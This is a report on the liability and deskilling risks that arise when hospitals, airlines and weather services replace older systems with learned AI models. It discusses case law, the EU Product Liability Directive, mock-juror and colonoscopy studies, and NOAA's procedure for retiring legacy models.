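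The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made completing it a priority for the next 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Software that writes a whole radiology report is harder to test than software that flags a collapsed lung, because its possible statements and errors cannot all be listed in advance.

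## Who is liable during and after the change

Approval lets a company sell a learned system, but a court may still have to decide who pays if the system harms someone. A person harmed by the new system's error may claim that an institution switched too early, and a person harmed while the old system was still in use may claim that it switched too late.

### The tugs without radios

An institution that keeps an old system may be liable even if most others keep it too. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Judge Learned Hand (1932), writing for a US appeals court in *The Tj Hooper*, upheld a ruling that the tugs were liable because they had no working radio receivers to pick up weather forecasts. He rejected the defence that most other tugs also lacked them.

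The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day. Four other tows on the same route had taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast because their own radios were out of order and the owner had not supplied any. Only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

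This was an easy case because a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to get the warning. The master of the *Montrose* also testified that he would have sheltered if he had heard the evening forecast, which linked the missing radio to the loss. Even so, each tug owed only half the damages for its barge, because the barges leaked and their pumps failed.

A person who sues a hospital for keeping an inferior system would need similar evidence that a better one was available, affordable and likely to have changed the outcome. That may be hard to show for a full replacement, because a learned system may be worse at something the old one did well, whereas a radio only added information. The claim is stronger if the hospital could cheaply have run the learned system alongside the old one.

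### Why public forecasters rarely pay

Unlike the tug owner, who had to pay for missing a forecast, the US government usually owes nothing for issuing a bad one. In November 1980, two lobster boats left Massachusetts after hearing forecasts of good weather. They met winds of more than 70 knots, and four fishermen died. A weather buoy in the area had been sending erratic wind readings, so the national centre had stopped passing them to forecasters. The families' expert testified that accurate readings would have allowed a warning in time for the boats to return, and the trial judge awarded damages.

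The appeals court reversed the award without deciding whether the faulty buoy had caused the bad forecast. In *Brown v. United States*, Aldrich (1986) explained that the government has not agreed to be sued over a "discretionary function", even if it used its discretion badly. If judges could require a better buoy, they could also require more staff or "more advanced computers", and Congress had left those decisions to itself and the agencies. A brief by the US Department of Justice cites a 2001 ruling that applied the same protection to a missing riptide warning. The same reasoning would probably cover NOAA's choice between the GFS and a learned model.

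The families also argued that the Weather Service should have told sailors it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. The court held that the agency could choose not to announce changes to its forecasting system. Public notices about a new model are good practice, but a user harmed by the lack of one would probably lose in court.

This immunity has a limit. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court held that the government could be liable for negligently letting the lamp go out in a lighthouse that it officially listed as working. Aldrich distinguished that false statement of fact from an inadequate prediction. A weather service might lose its protection if it told users that a physics-based backup was running when it had switched the backup off.

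The exception also protects aviation regulators. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims that the government was liable for only spot-checking aircraft designs, so someone harmed by a faulty machine-learning component would mainly have to sue the manufacturer or the airline. Private forecasting companies don't have this immunity.

### Device makers and the two routes to market

US law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. This bar, called *preemption*, can block a patient's lawsuit under state law, because a verdict against the manufacturer would in effect require a different design or warning.

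Whether federal law blocks a patient's state-law claims against a device maker depends largely on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA had found it equivalent to an older device without setting specific safety requirements for its design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked claims over a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, because the catheter had full premarket approval. For that approval, the FDA reviews a device's safety and effectiveness directly, then requires the maker to keep to the approved design. Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking federal requirements.

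Most machine-learning imaging software has only 510(k) clearance, so patients can still sue its manufacturers under state law. The first software for marking mammograms, from 1998, had full approval, which gives manufacturers more protection from these suits. A hospital that replaced it with a cleared neural network may therefore have made it easier for patients to sue the manufacturer.

### Clinicians and the standard of care

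A patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor fell below the *standard of care* and that this caused harm. The standard is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same situation, and other doctors usually testify about it. Custom therefore counts for more in medicine than in towing, but it does not always protect the doctor. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later decisions that cite Hand's, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although eye doctors did not routinely test patients that young.

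A radiologist who works without AI is unlikely to fall below the standard of care while many colleagues do the same. Trials such as Sweden's MASAI could change that. A radiologist who has the software and overrules a correct alert already faces a greater risk of liability.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the facts. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives some of the exact percentages. These are the results for the brain bleed:

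| What jurors heard about the AI | Found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, and jurors learned that half its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but in the brain case, the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when it had missed it. In the lung case, 78.7% of jurors blamed the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with 63.5% when it had missed it. Telling jurors the software's false alarm rate eliminated the difference in the brain case.

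These participants read short descriptions and did not hear opposing experts or days of testimony, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. But the direction of the effect fits earlier work. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before a patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the US experiments as showing that jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject the advice. It notes that in some countries court-appointed experts decide liability, so the American pattern may not hold there.

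Whether the radiologist also reads the scan before seeing the AI's result affects the verdict too. For a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's team recruited nearly 300 mock jurors (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). One group heard about a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and the other heard about a radiologist who read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A hospital that adopts double reading for legal protection loses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

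Radiologists sometimes have good reasons to overrule the software. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists said false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 2 trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. But readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said that legal concerns made it hard not to follow up a positive AI result. They also worried that false alarms could lead to invasive tests, which can cause complications.

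### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

People harmed by learned systems in Europe will soon find it easier to sue the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous law, so an old system and its replacement may fall under different rules while they run in parallel.

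The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data. It excludes property used only for work and gives businesses no claim for their own losses. A farmer who loses a crop after a bad forecast, or an applicant wrongly refused a loan, would have to rely on other laws.

Several of its rules matter to institutions that are changing systems:

- A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. So can a hospital that substantially modifies a purchased system, for example by retraining it for a new purpose that creates a new risk.
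- Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after sale. They can't do so if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
- A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. This protects the maker of an old system, but a patient can still sue a hospital for carelessly continuing to use it, because the directive leaves negligence claims to other law.
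- If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

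The rule on complexity may matter most for neural networks, because a claimant can't point to a faulty line of code in the weights. The claimant still needs some evidence that a defect is likely. A record of the old system giving the right answer on the same input could help.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its act in October. If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

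National laws will also differ. Most published laws and drafts let manufacturers argue that science could not have revealed the defect at the time, but Finland's draft does not, the law firm Covington (2025) notes. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, which could include a comparison of two systems' logs. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how companies present existing evidence.

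The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts presume a causal link and order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. The Commission officially withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that Parliament's legal affairs committee voted that December against challenging the withdrawal in court. A patient who blames a hospital for how it used an AI system therefore still depends mostly on national negligence law.

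### When two logged outputs disagree

Running the old and new systems in parallel creates evidence for claimants. If the institution makes a mistake and one of the two systems was right, a claimant can point to the warning in the institution's own files. With only one system, the claimant would have to argue that a better one would have caught the mistake.

Even a trial whose output nobody sees at the time can create this problem. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 scans checked for brain bleeds. The tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which the second radiologist had also missed. But 209 scans without a bleed needed expert review as well, because at least one radiologist or tool had disagreed with the rest. A hospital that ran such tools silently and read the logs a month later would discover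 missed bleeds too late to help the patients. Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide whether someone will check urgent disagreements the same day.

Deleting the logs can weaken a defendant's case. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and European courts will be able to presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose its evidence. The new EU directive also allows claims for up to ten years, so a manufacturer that deletes its logs after two may lose the records that would have cleared it. Practice varies among hospitals, and *Radiologist burnout* reports that some keep the AI's findings permanently with the images.

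Suppose a hospital's older software marks a spot on a chest X-ray and its new neural network does not. The radiologist sees both results, follows the network and reports a normal scan. Fourteen months later, doctors find lung cancer in the same place. The records would matter to each party in different ways:

| Party | What it would try to show | Records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A careful radiologist would have investigated the spot, and earlier treatment would have helped | The X-ray, both outputs, what the screen displayed, earlier disagreements and staff complaints |
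| Radiologist | The decision was reasonable and followed hospital policy | The viewing history, the written policy, training records and the error rates available that day |
| Hospital | It had good reason to prefer the network and a sensible rule for disagreements | The acceptance test, the parallel-run results and the minutes of the decision to switch |
| Network's maker | The network performed as promised, or the hospital misused it | The exact version, test results, warnings, update history and reports from other hospitals |

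The outcome of the case could depend largely on when the hospital switched systems. If the old software was still the official system, the radiologist relied on a product that was being tested. If the hospital had already made the network official, the radiologist followed normal practice, and the patient would have more reason to question the hospital's decision to switch.

The disagreement log would also help to show what precautions the hospital should have taken. In a later barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if:

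B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Imagine that over the previous year, the older software alone had flagged 2,000 X-rays, and 10 of those patients turned out to have cancer. A second reading costs €20 and would catch half of the cancers, and a late diagnosis causes a loss of €50,000. For each flagged X-ray, the second reading would prevent an expected loss of:

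(10 / 2,000) × ½ × €50,000 = €125

On these figures, the hospital should have paid for second readings, even if the network was much more accurate overall. The same log also helps the radiologist, because 199 of 200 such flags were false alarms, and the mock-juror experiment suggests that jurors are more lenient when they know the false-alarm rate. Courts rarely do the calculation so literally, and a late diagnosis is hard to price. But a hospital that has the log can't easily claim it didn't know the risk.

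Under the EU's product liability directive, the patient could also sue the network's maker without proving carelessness. One missed tumour would not prove a defect, since no detector finds them all. The older software's success would not prove one either, because a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The patient could reply that the network is meant to prevent harm, and that courts must consider whether such a product failed in that purpose. Courts have yet to decide how these two provisions apply to a detector that is better on average but missed this tumour.

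### Whether liability slows adoption too much or too little

People who think liability holds back useful technology point to doctors' fear of being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named lawsuits as a source of stress. Tobia and colleagues describe legal scholars' concern that doctors will avoid beneficial AI if following its unusual advice exposes them to claims. Lawsuits may also bias decisions towards delay, because patients can identify the error when a new system harms them but may never find out that a better system would have saved them.

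A fine under the AI Act does not compensate anyone who was hurt, but centre-right politicians in Brussels argue that the Act already provides enough regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission's technology chief has said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the Commission to bring back liability rules for AI. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared a harmful AI system to an exploding phone charger, for which people would expect the manufacturer to pay. Supporters of these rules can also argue that makers have less reason to prevent errors they don't have to pay for. US weather agencies are largely immune from liability, and *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*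 reported in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable, leaving responsibility with the doctor who made the final decision.

The mock-juror studies weaken the claim that liability mainly discourages AI. In those experiments, a doctor who has the software is legally safer agreeing with it, so fear of lawsuits may lead doctors to defer to it too readily. The studies don't measure how many hospitals buy or reject AI because of legal risk, so they can't settle whether adoption is too slow. They give more support to changing who bears the risk, because a radiologist can't retrain the network or set its alarm threshold, yet a jury may blame the radiologist when their findings differ. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to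 share it with the manufacturer.

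## Keeping staff able to work without the learned system

A radiologist who is responsible for a reading must be able to tell when the software is wrong, but may lose that ability once the software does most of the searching. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's or an organisation's ability to do a task after a machine takes it over, and it can affect three groups. Operators, such as doctors and pilots, stop practising the task. Experts, such as weather forecasters, may lose the knowledge they need to judge the output. Developers who could repair the mechanistic system leave or move to other work, and nobody replaces them.

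A fallback depends on staff who can work without the learned system as much as on the old software. Suppose the backup system starts correctly 99% of the time, but staff can use it properly only 70% of the time. The fallback then works about 69% of the time, and making the backup system more reliable cannot raise that above 70%.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who supervise automated plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain by doing the routine work the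 machine now does. Failures also tend to happen in abnormal conditions, so the operator needs more skill than before despite having had less practice.

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to do the work by hand, experience their successors would not have. An institution may therefore see no problem for years after it adopts a learned system, until its older staff retire. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

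### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals track this share, called the adenoma detection rate. Learned software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI software in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it and the three months after. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The comparison leaves out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience,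 and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without the software fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the prompts pay less attention without them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across colonoscopy videos when the software was on.

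But the centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left room for more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors may have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier or more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Zhou points out that the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection.

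The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. Randomised trials of such software typically show a gain of about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with the software on should have stayed near or above 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would explain why both rates were lower.

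Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. A large study of US veterans' hospitals makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The difference between these changes is 4.9 points, and the doctors in the comparison group had not been given the software that might have weakened their skills.

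In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned the word "deskilling" and proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors scan each image less closely and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the loss might be larger than reported, because the study did not count a type of growth that looks different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply, the Polish team agreed that this was possible and described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

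### Studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

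| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after removal than at the start. As with the bank's fraud model, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a real one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in the Polish study.

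Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore fade once the software is gone. A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that installed the software in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients over three years. The hospital's doctors worked both with and without the software throughout, as in Poland, but their detection rate without it did not decline. However, ordinary gains in experience over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

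According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and doctors' reasoning, the evidence that relying on AI causes harm comes from single studies or weak designs. Doctors may well pay less attention on days without the software, but nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have long worked with automation, and researchers can test them safely in simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls turned off, yet most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well.

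The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. When they had to navigate this way, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. The pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks.

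Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. But their results match a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but became worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

Pilots' manual flying skills can fade too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent practice predicted precise flying better than total experience did, and long-haul pilots get little practice because they make few landings. Pilots may also misjudge their own ability. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the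 standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre.

### Forecasters and "meteorological cancer"

Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service gave his fellow forecasters a similar warning in 1977. Computer guidance had become good enough for a busy forecaster to pass on with few changes, a habit he called "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*. He feared that forecasters would stop practising meteorology and merely relay the computer's output.

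Later researchers measured how much forecasters add. Baars and Mass (2005) compared a year of official forecasts for 29 US locations with a simple average of three statistically corrected model forecasts. By most measures, the average was at least as good almost everywhere. Forecasters did best relative to the average on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) found that next-day predictions of heavy rain by forecasters at the national Weather Prediction Center were 20–40% better than those of two American physics-based models and 5–15% better than those of ECMWF's model, but no better than those of the best corrected ensemble.

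These results do not show that Snellman's disease spread, because the forecasters' advantage would shrink as the guidance improved even if their skill stayed the same, and neither study asked them to work without guidance. They do support Bainbridge's view of where people matter most, because forecasters improved on the guidance most in unusual weather.

In Cueto's *AI weather model to land in Canada*, Jean-François Caron of Environment and Climate Change Canada said that meteorologists will still interpret the output of Canada's hybrid weather model and that adopting it will not eliminate jobs. Cindy Day, a Halifax meteorologist with more than 40 years' experience, doubted that analysing large amounts of past weather would help much when the climate is changing so fast. The Canadian tests showed real gains in the later days of the forecast, so her doubt does not hold for average accuracy.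 But a forecaster must understand the weather independently of the model to recognise a day when the past is a poor guide.

Forecasters spend years learning a physics-based model's tendencies, but a learned model has different ones, so keeping forecasters employed does not by itself preserve that understanding. A smooth map several days ahead may reflect the learned model's usual blurring rather than calm weather. The model's faults can also change each time developers retrain it, as happened between versions of AIFS. Forecasters who still read the physics-based forecast can check the learned one against it. Dueben and colleagues regard traditional models as crucial for understanding how well learned ones perform.

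### Losing the people who maintain the physics

Developers of the old system are easier to overlook than forecasters, because users never meet them. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) reported that recent federal budget cuts had depleted modelling expertise at NOAA and across the US research and operations community. Although machine learning did not cause this loss, good forecasts from a learned system may make it easier for managers to leave the vacancies unfilled.

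A physics-based model kept as a backup still needs maintenance. Satellites fail, new ones send data in different formats, and computer centres replace their processors. Each change requires staff who know which parts of the program it will affect and can tell a harmless difference in the output from a fault. As long as learned forecasts still start from a physics-based analysis, the learned system also depends on these staff.

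Dueben and colleagues expect AI coding agents to take over much of this work, including writing, testing and adapting code for new hardware. A program would then depend less on people who understand every layer and more on good tests, written specifications and clear records of changes. This could ease the staffing problem, since an agent may be able to move an old model to new processors faster than a depleted team could. But someone still has to decide what the tests should check. A team that has forgotten why a cloud formula is there may not notice that the tropical rainfall is wrong if every test passes.

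Developers who rely on agents may also learn less about the code. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The trial measured learning on one short task, not the loss of an established skill, but the maintainers of a fallback would have to diagnose errors in an emergency.

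### Skills that can be allowed to lapse

An institution can't preserve every old skill, and some are not worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 or 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. His example is encouraging, but hospitals still needed surgeons who could perform open surgery during those years.

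The colonoscopy figures allow a rough calculation. If the software adds *g* percentage points to detection when it is on, and doctors lose *d* points when it is off, patients gain overall as long as the share of procedures without it is below:

g / (g + d)

With a gain of 5 points, roughly as in the veterans' hospitals, and the Polish loss of 6, the limit is about 45%. A hospital whose software fails for two days a year would gain far more from it than it lost. The hospital could also postpone most of those two days' colonoscopies, whereas a flight crew can't postpone a landing when its automation fails on approach.

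The calculation leaves out cases where the software is running but wrong. If people need the skill to catch the software's errors, the institution has to maintain that skill even if outages never happen. Institutions can also misjudge what they will need. Lenharo reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software that contained no AI for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

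### Comparing the remedies

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" to deskilling. The available remedies differ mainly in cost and in which group they suit.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without the tool | Recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill, but the colonoscopy studies conflict | The tool's benefit on those days |
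| Simulator sessions or replayed cases | They reveal lapses safely, but nobody can rehearse an unforeseen failure | Equipment and staff time |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the output | Psychological research suggests it may help, with little direct evidence on keeping skills | Slower work |
| A retained core team | No trials, but someone has to repair the fallback | Salaries every year |

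Both letters to the journal recommend periods of work with the AI off. The Polish centres had in effect already done this, because they performed 47% of their colonoscopies after the change without the software. Either that much practice did not prevent the fall, or the fall was not a loss of skill. Hospitals therefore have little reason to adopt AI-off days widely before someone tests them, especially since the risk falls on patients. At a hospital that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, switching off the software one day in ten could leave about five patients a year with undetected adenomas.

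Practice is easier for an airline to arrange, since a crew can fly by hand in good weather with the automation ready to take over. But Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid doing so for fear of triggering flight-data monitoring alerts. An airline that wants its pilots to practise has to stop treating small deviations during practice as misconduct. Most pilots in the survey did not consider simulator training alone sufficient.

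Recording their own judgement before seeing the system's output is probably the best first step for forecasters and radiologists. A forecaster can write down tomorrow's maximum temperature from the observations before opening any model, and a radiologist can record a finding before seeing the software's marks. This also builds a record of how well they perform unaided. The practice doesn't work with colonoscopy software, which marks growths while the doctor is looking.

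Developers need real work on the old system rather than occasional drills, and the team has to be large enough to keep working when people leave. If each specialist has a 15% chance of leaving in any year and the institution hires no replacements, there is a 31% chance that a team of two will both be gone within five years, and a 10% chance that a team of four will all be gone. The real risk is higher because budget cuts tend to remove several people at once.

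### Measuring skill before and after

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. An institution has to begin before the learned system arrives, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline later. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task with known answers, such as old scans with confirmed diagnoses or past storms. Include normal cases, so that false alarms count too.
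2. Test staff without the tool before the change, then again after three months, a year and three years. Use new cases of similar difficulty each time.
3. Add a test with the tool on in which some of its outputs are wrong, and record how many of these errors staff catch.
4. Introduce the tool to some teams later than others, and choose the order at random.
5. Fix in advance how large a loss would lead to retraining.

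The later teams show what would have happened anyway. With *U* for the average score without the tool, the estimated effect is:

(U_after − U_before) for teams with the tool − (U_after − U_before) for teams without it

If scores fall from 80 to 74 in the first group and from 79 to 77 in the second, the estimated loss from the tool is 4 points, not 6. The Polish study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the software's effect from that of the extra patients. The veterans' hospitals had one, but they measured detection with the software available. The hospitals have since decided to buy the software for every facility, so they will soon have no comparison group.

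A doctor's routine results vary too much by chance to show whether that doctor's skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 810 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before the change and 34 after it. A prepared test with added disease cases needs fewer readings but, like the reader studies of imaging software, is an imperfect guide to everyday work.

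Developers need a different kind of test. Once a year, the institution can hide a fault in a copy of the old system and time how long the team takes to find it. It can also ask someone other than the usual expert to restart the system from the written instructions and produce a correct forecast by the deadline.

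## Switching off the old system and keeping a way back

An institution can choose when to stop using an old system if its staff can still run and repair it. NOAA's *Legacy Model Retirement* is the most explicit public procedure for making that choice. It covers replacing physics-based weather models with other physics-based models, which is easier than switching to machine learning because the old and new models produce similar outputs and the same developers can usually work on both.

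### NOAA's procedure

Carley, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigation Efforts to Address Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) v1 Dynamical Core*, describe a plan to merge 21 separate forecast systems into eight. For each old model, NOAA's procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Name the new system that will take over its work.
2. Ask users and developers what the old model depends on and what depends on it, then write a transition plan for each forecast product.
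3. Compare the two systems' skill using an agreed set of measures, calculated with shared software called METplus.
4. Invite public comments on the proposed retirement.
5. Publish a date, and switch the old model off once the new one has matched or beaten it on both skill and delivery of products.

NOAA notes that users often resist the retirement of old models, and gives this as a reason for planning retirements openly. It also wants to switch old models off promptly, because merging systems saves little while the old ones keep running.

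NOAA changed parts of its plan. It had intended to retire the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), its hourly model for thunderstorms and other small-scale weather, when the first version of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) arrived, but it kept HRRR. It had also intended to retire the NAM's main continental forecast only after upgrading its global models, but it shut down the whole NAM on the day RRFS entered service.

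### The end of the NAM

The NAM had run since about 2005, according to Wulfeck, and its last major upgrade was in 2017. Pyle (2026), in *RRFS/REFS Webinar*, gives three reasons for retiring it and several related systems. The systems duplicated one another, maintaining them held back new development, and they used computing and network capacity that NOAA wanted for newer models. Moving such old software to new computers was a particular worry.

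It took years to show that RRFS was at least as good as HRRR. In test forecasts from 2020 and 2021, RRFS storms at the 90th percentile for size covered twice the area of HRRR storms at the same percentile, and in late 2023 RRFS storms were still too intense and too large. The two systems used much the same formulas for clouds and rain, so Carley and colleagues blamed the dynamical core of RRFS. They still recommended finishing the first version for its wider coverage and replacing the core in the second version, probably while keeping HRRR as protection against bad storm forecasts.

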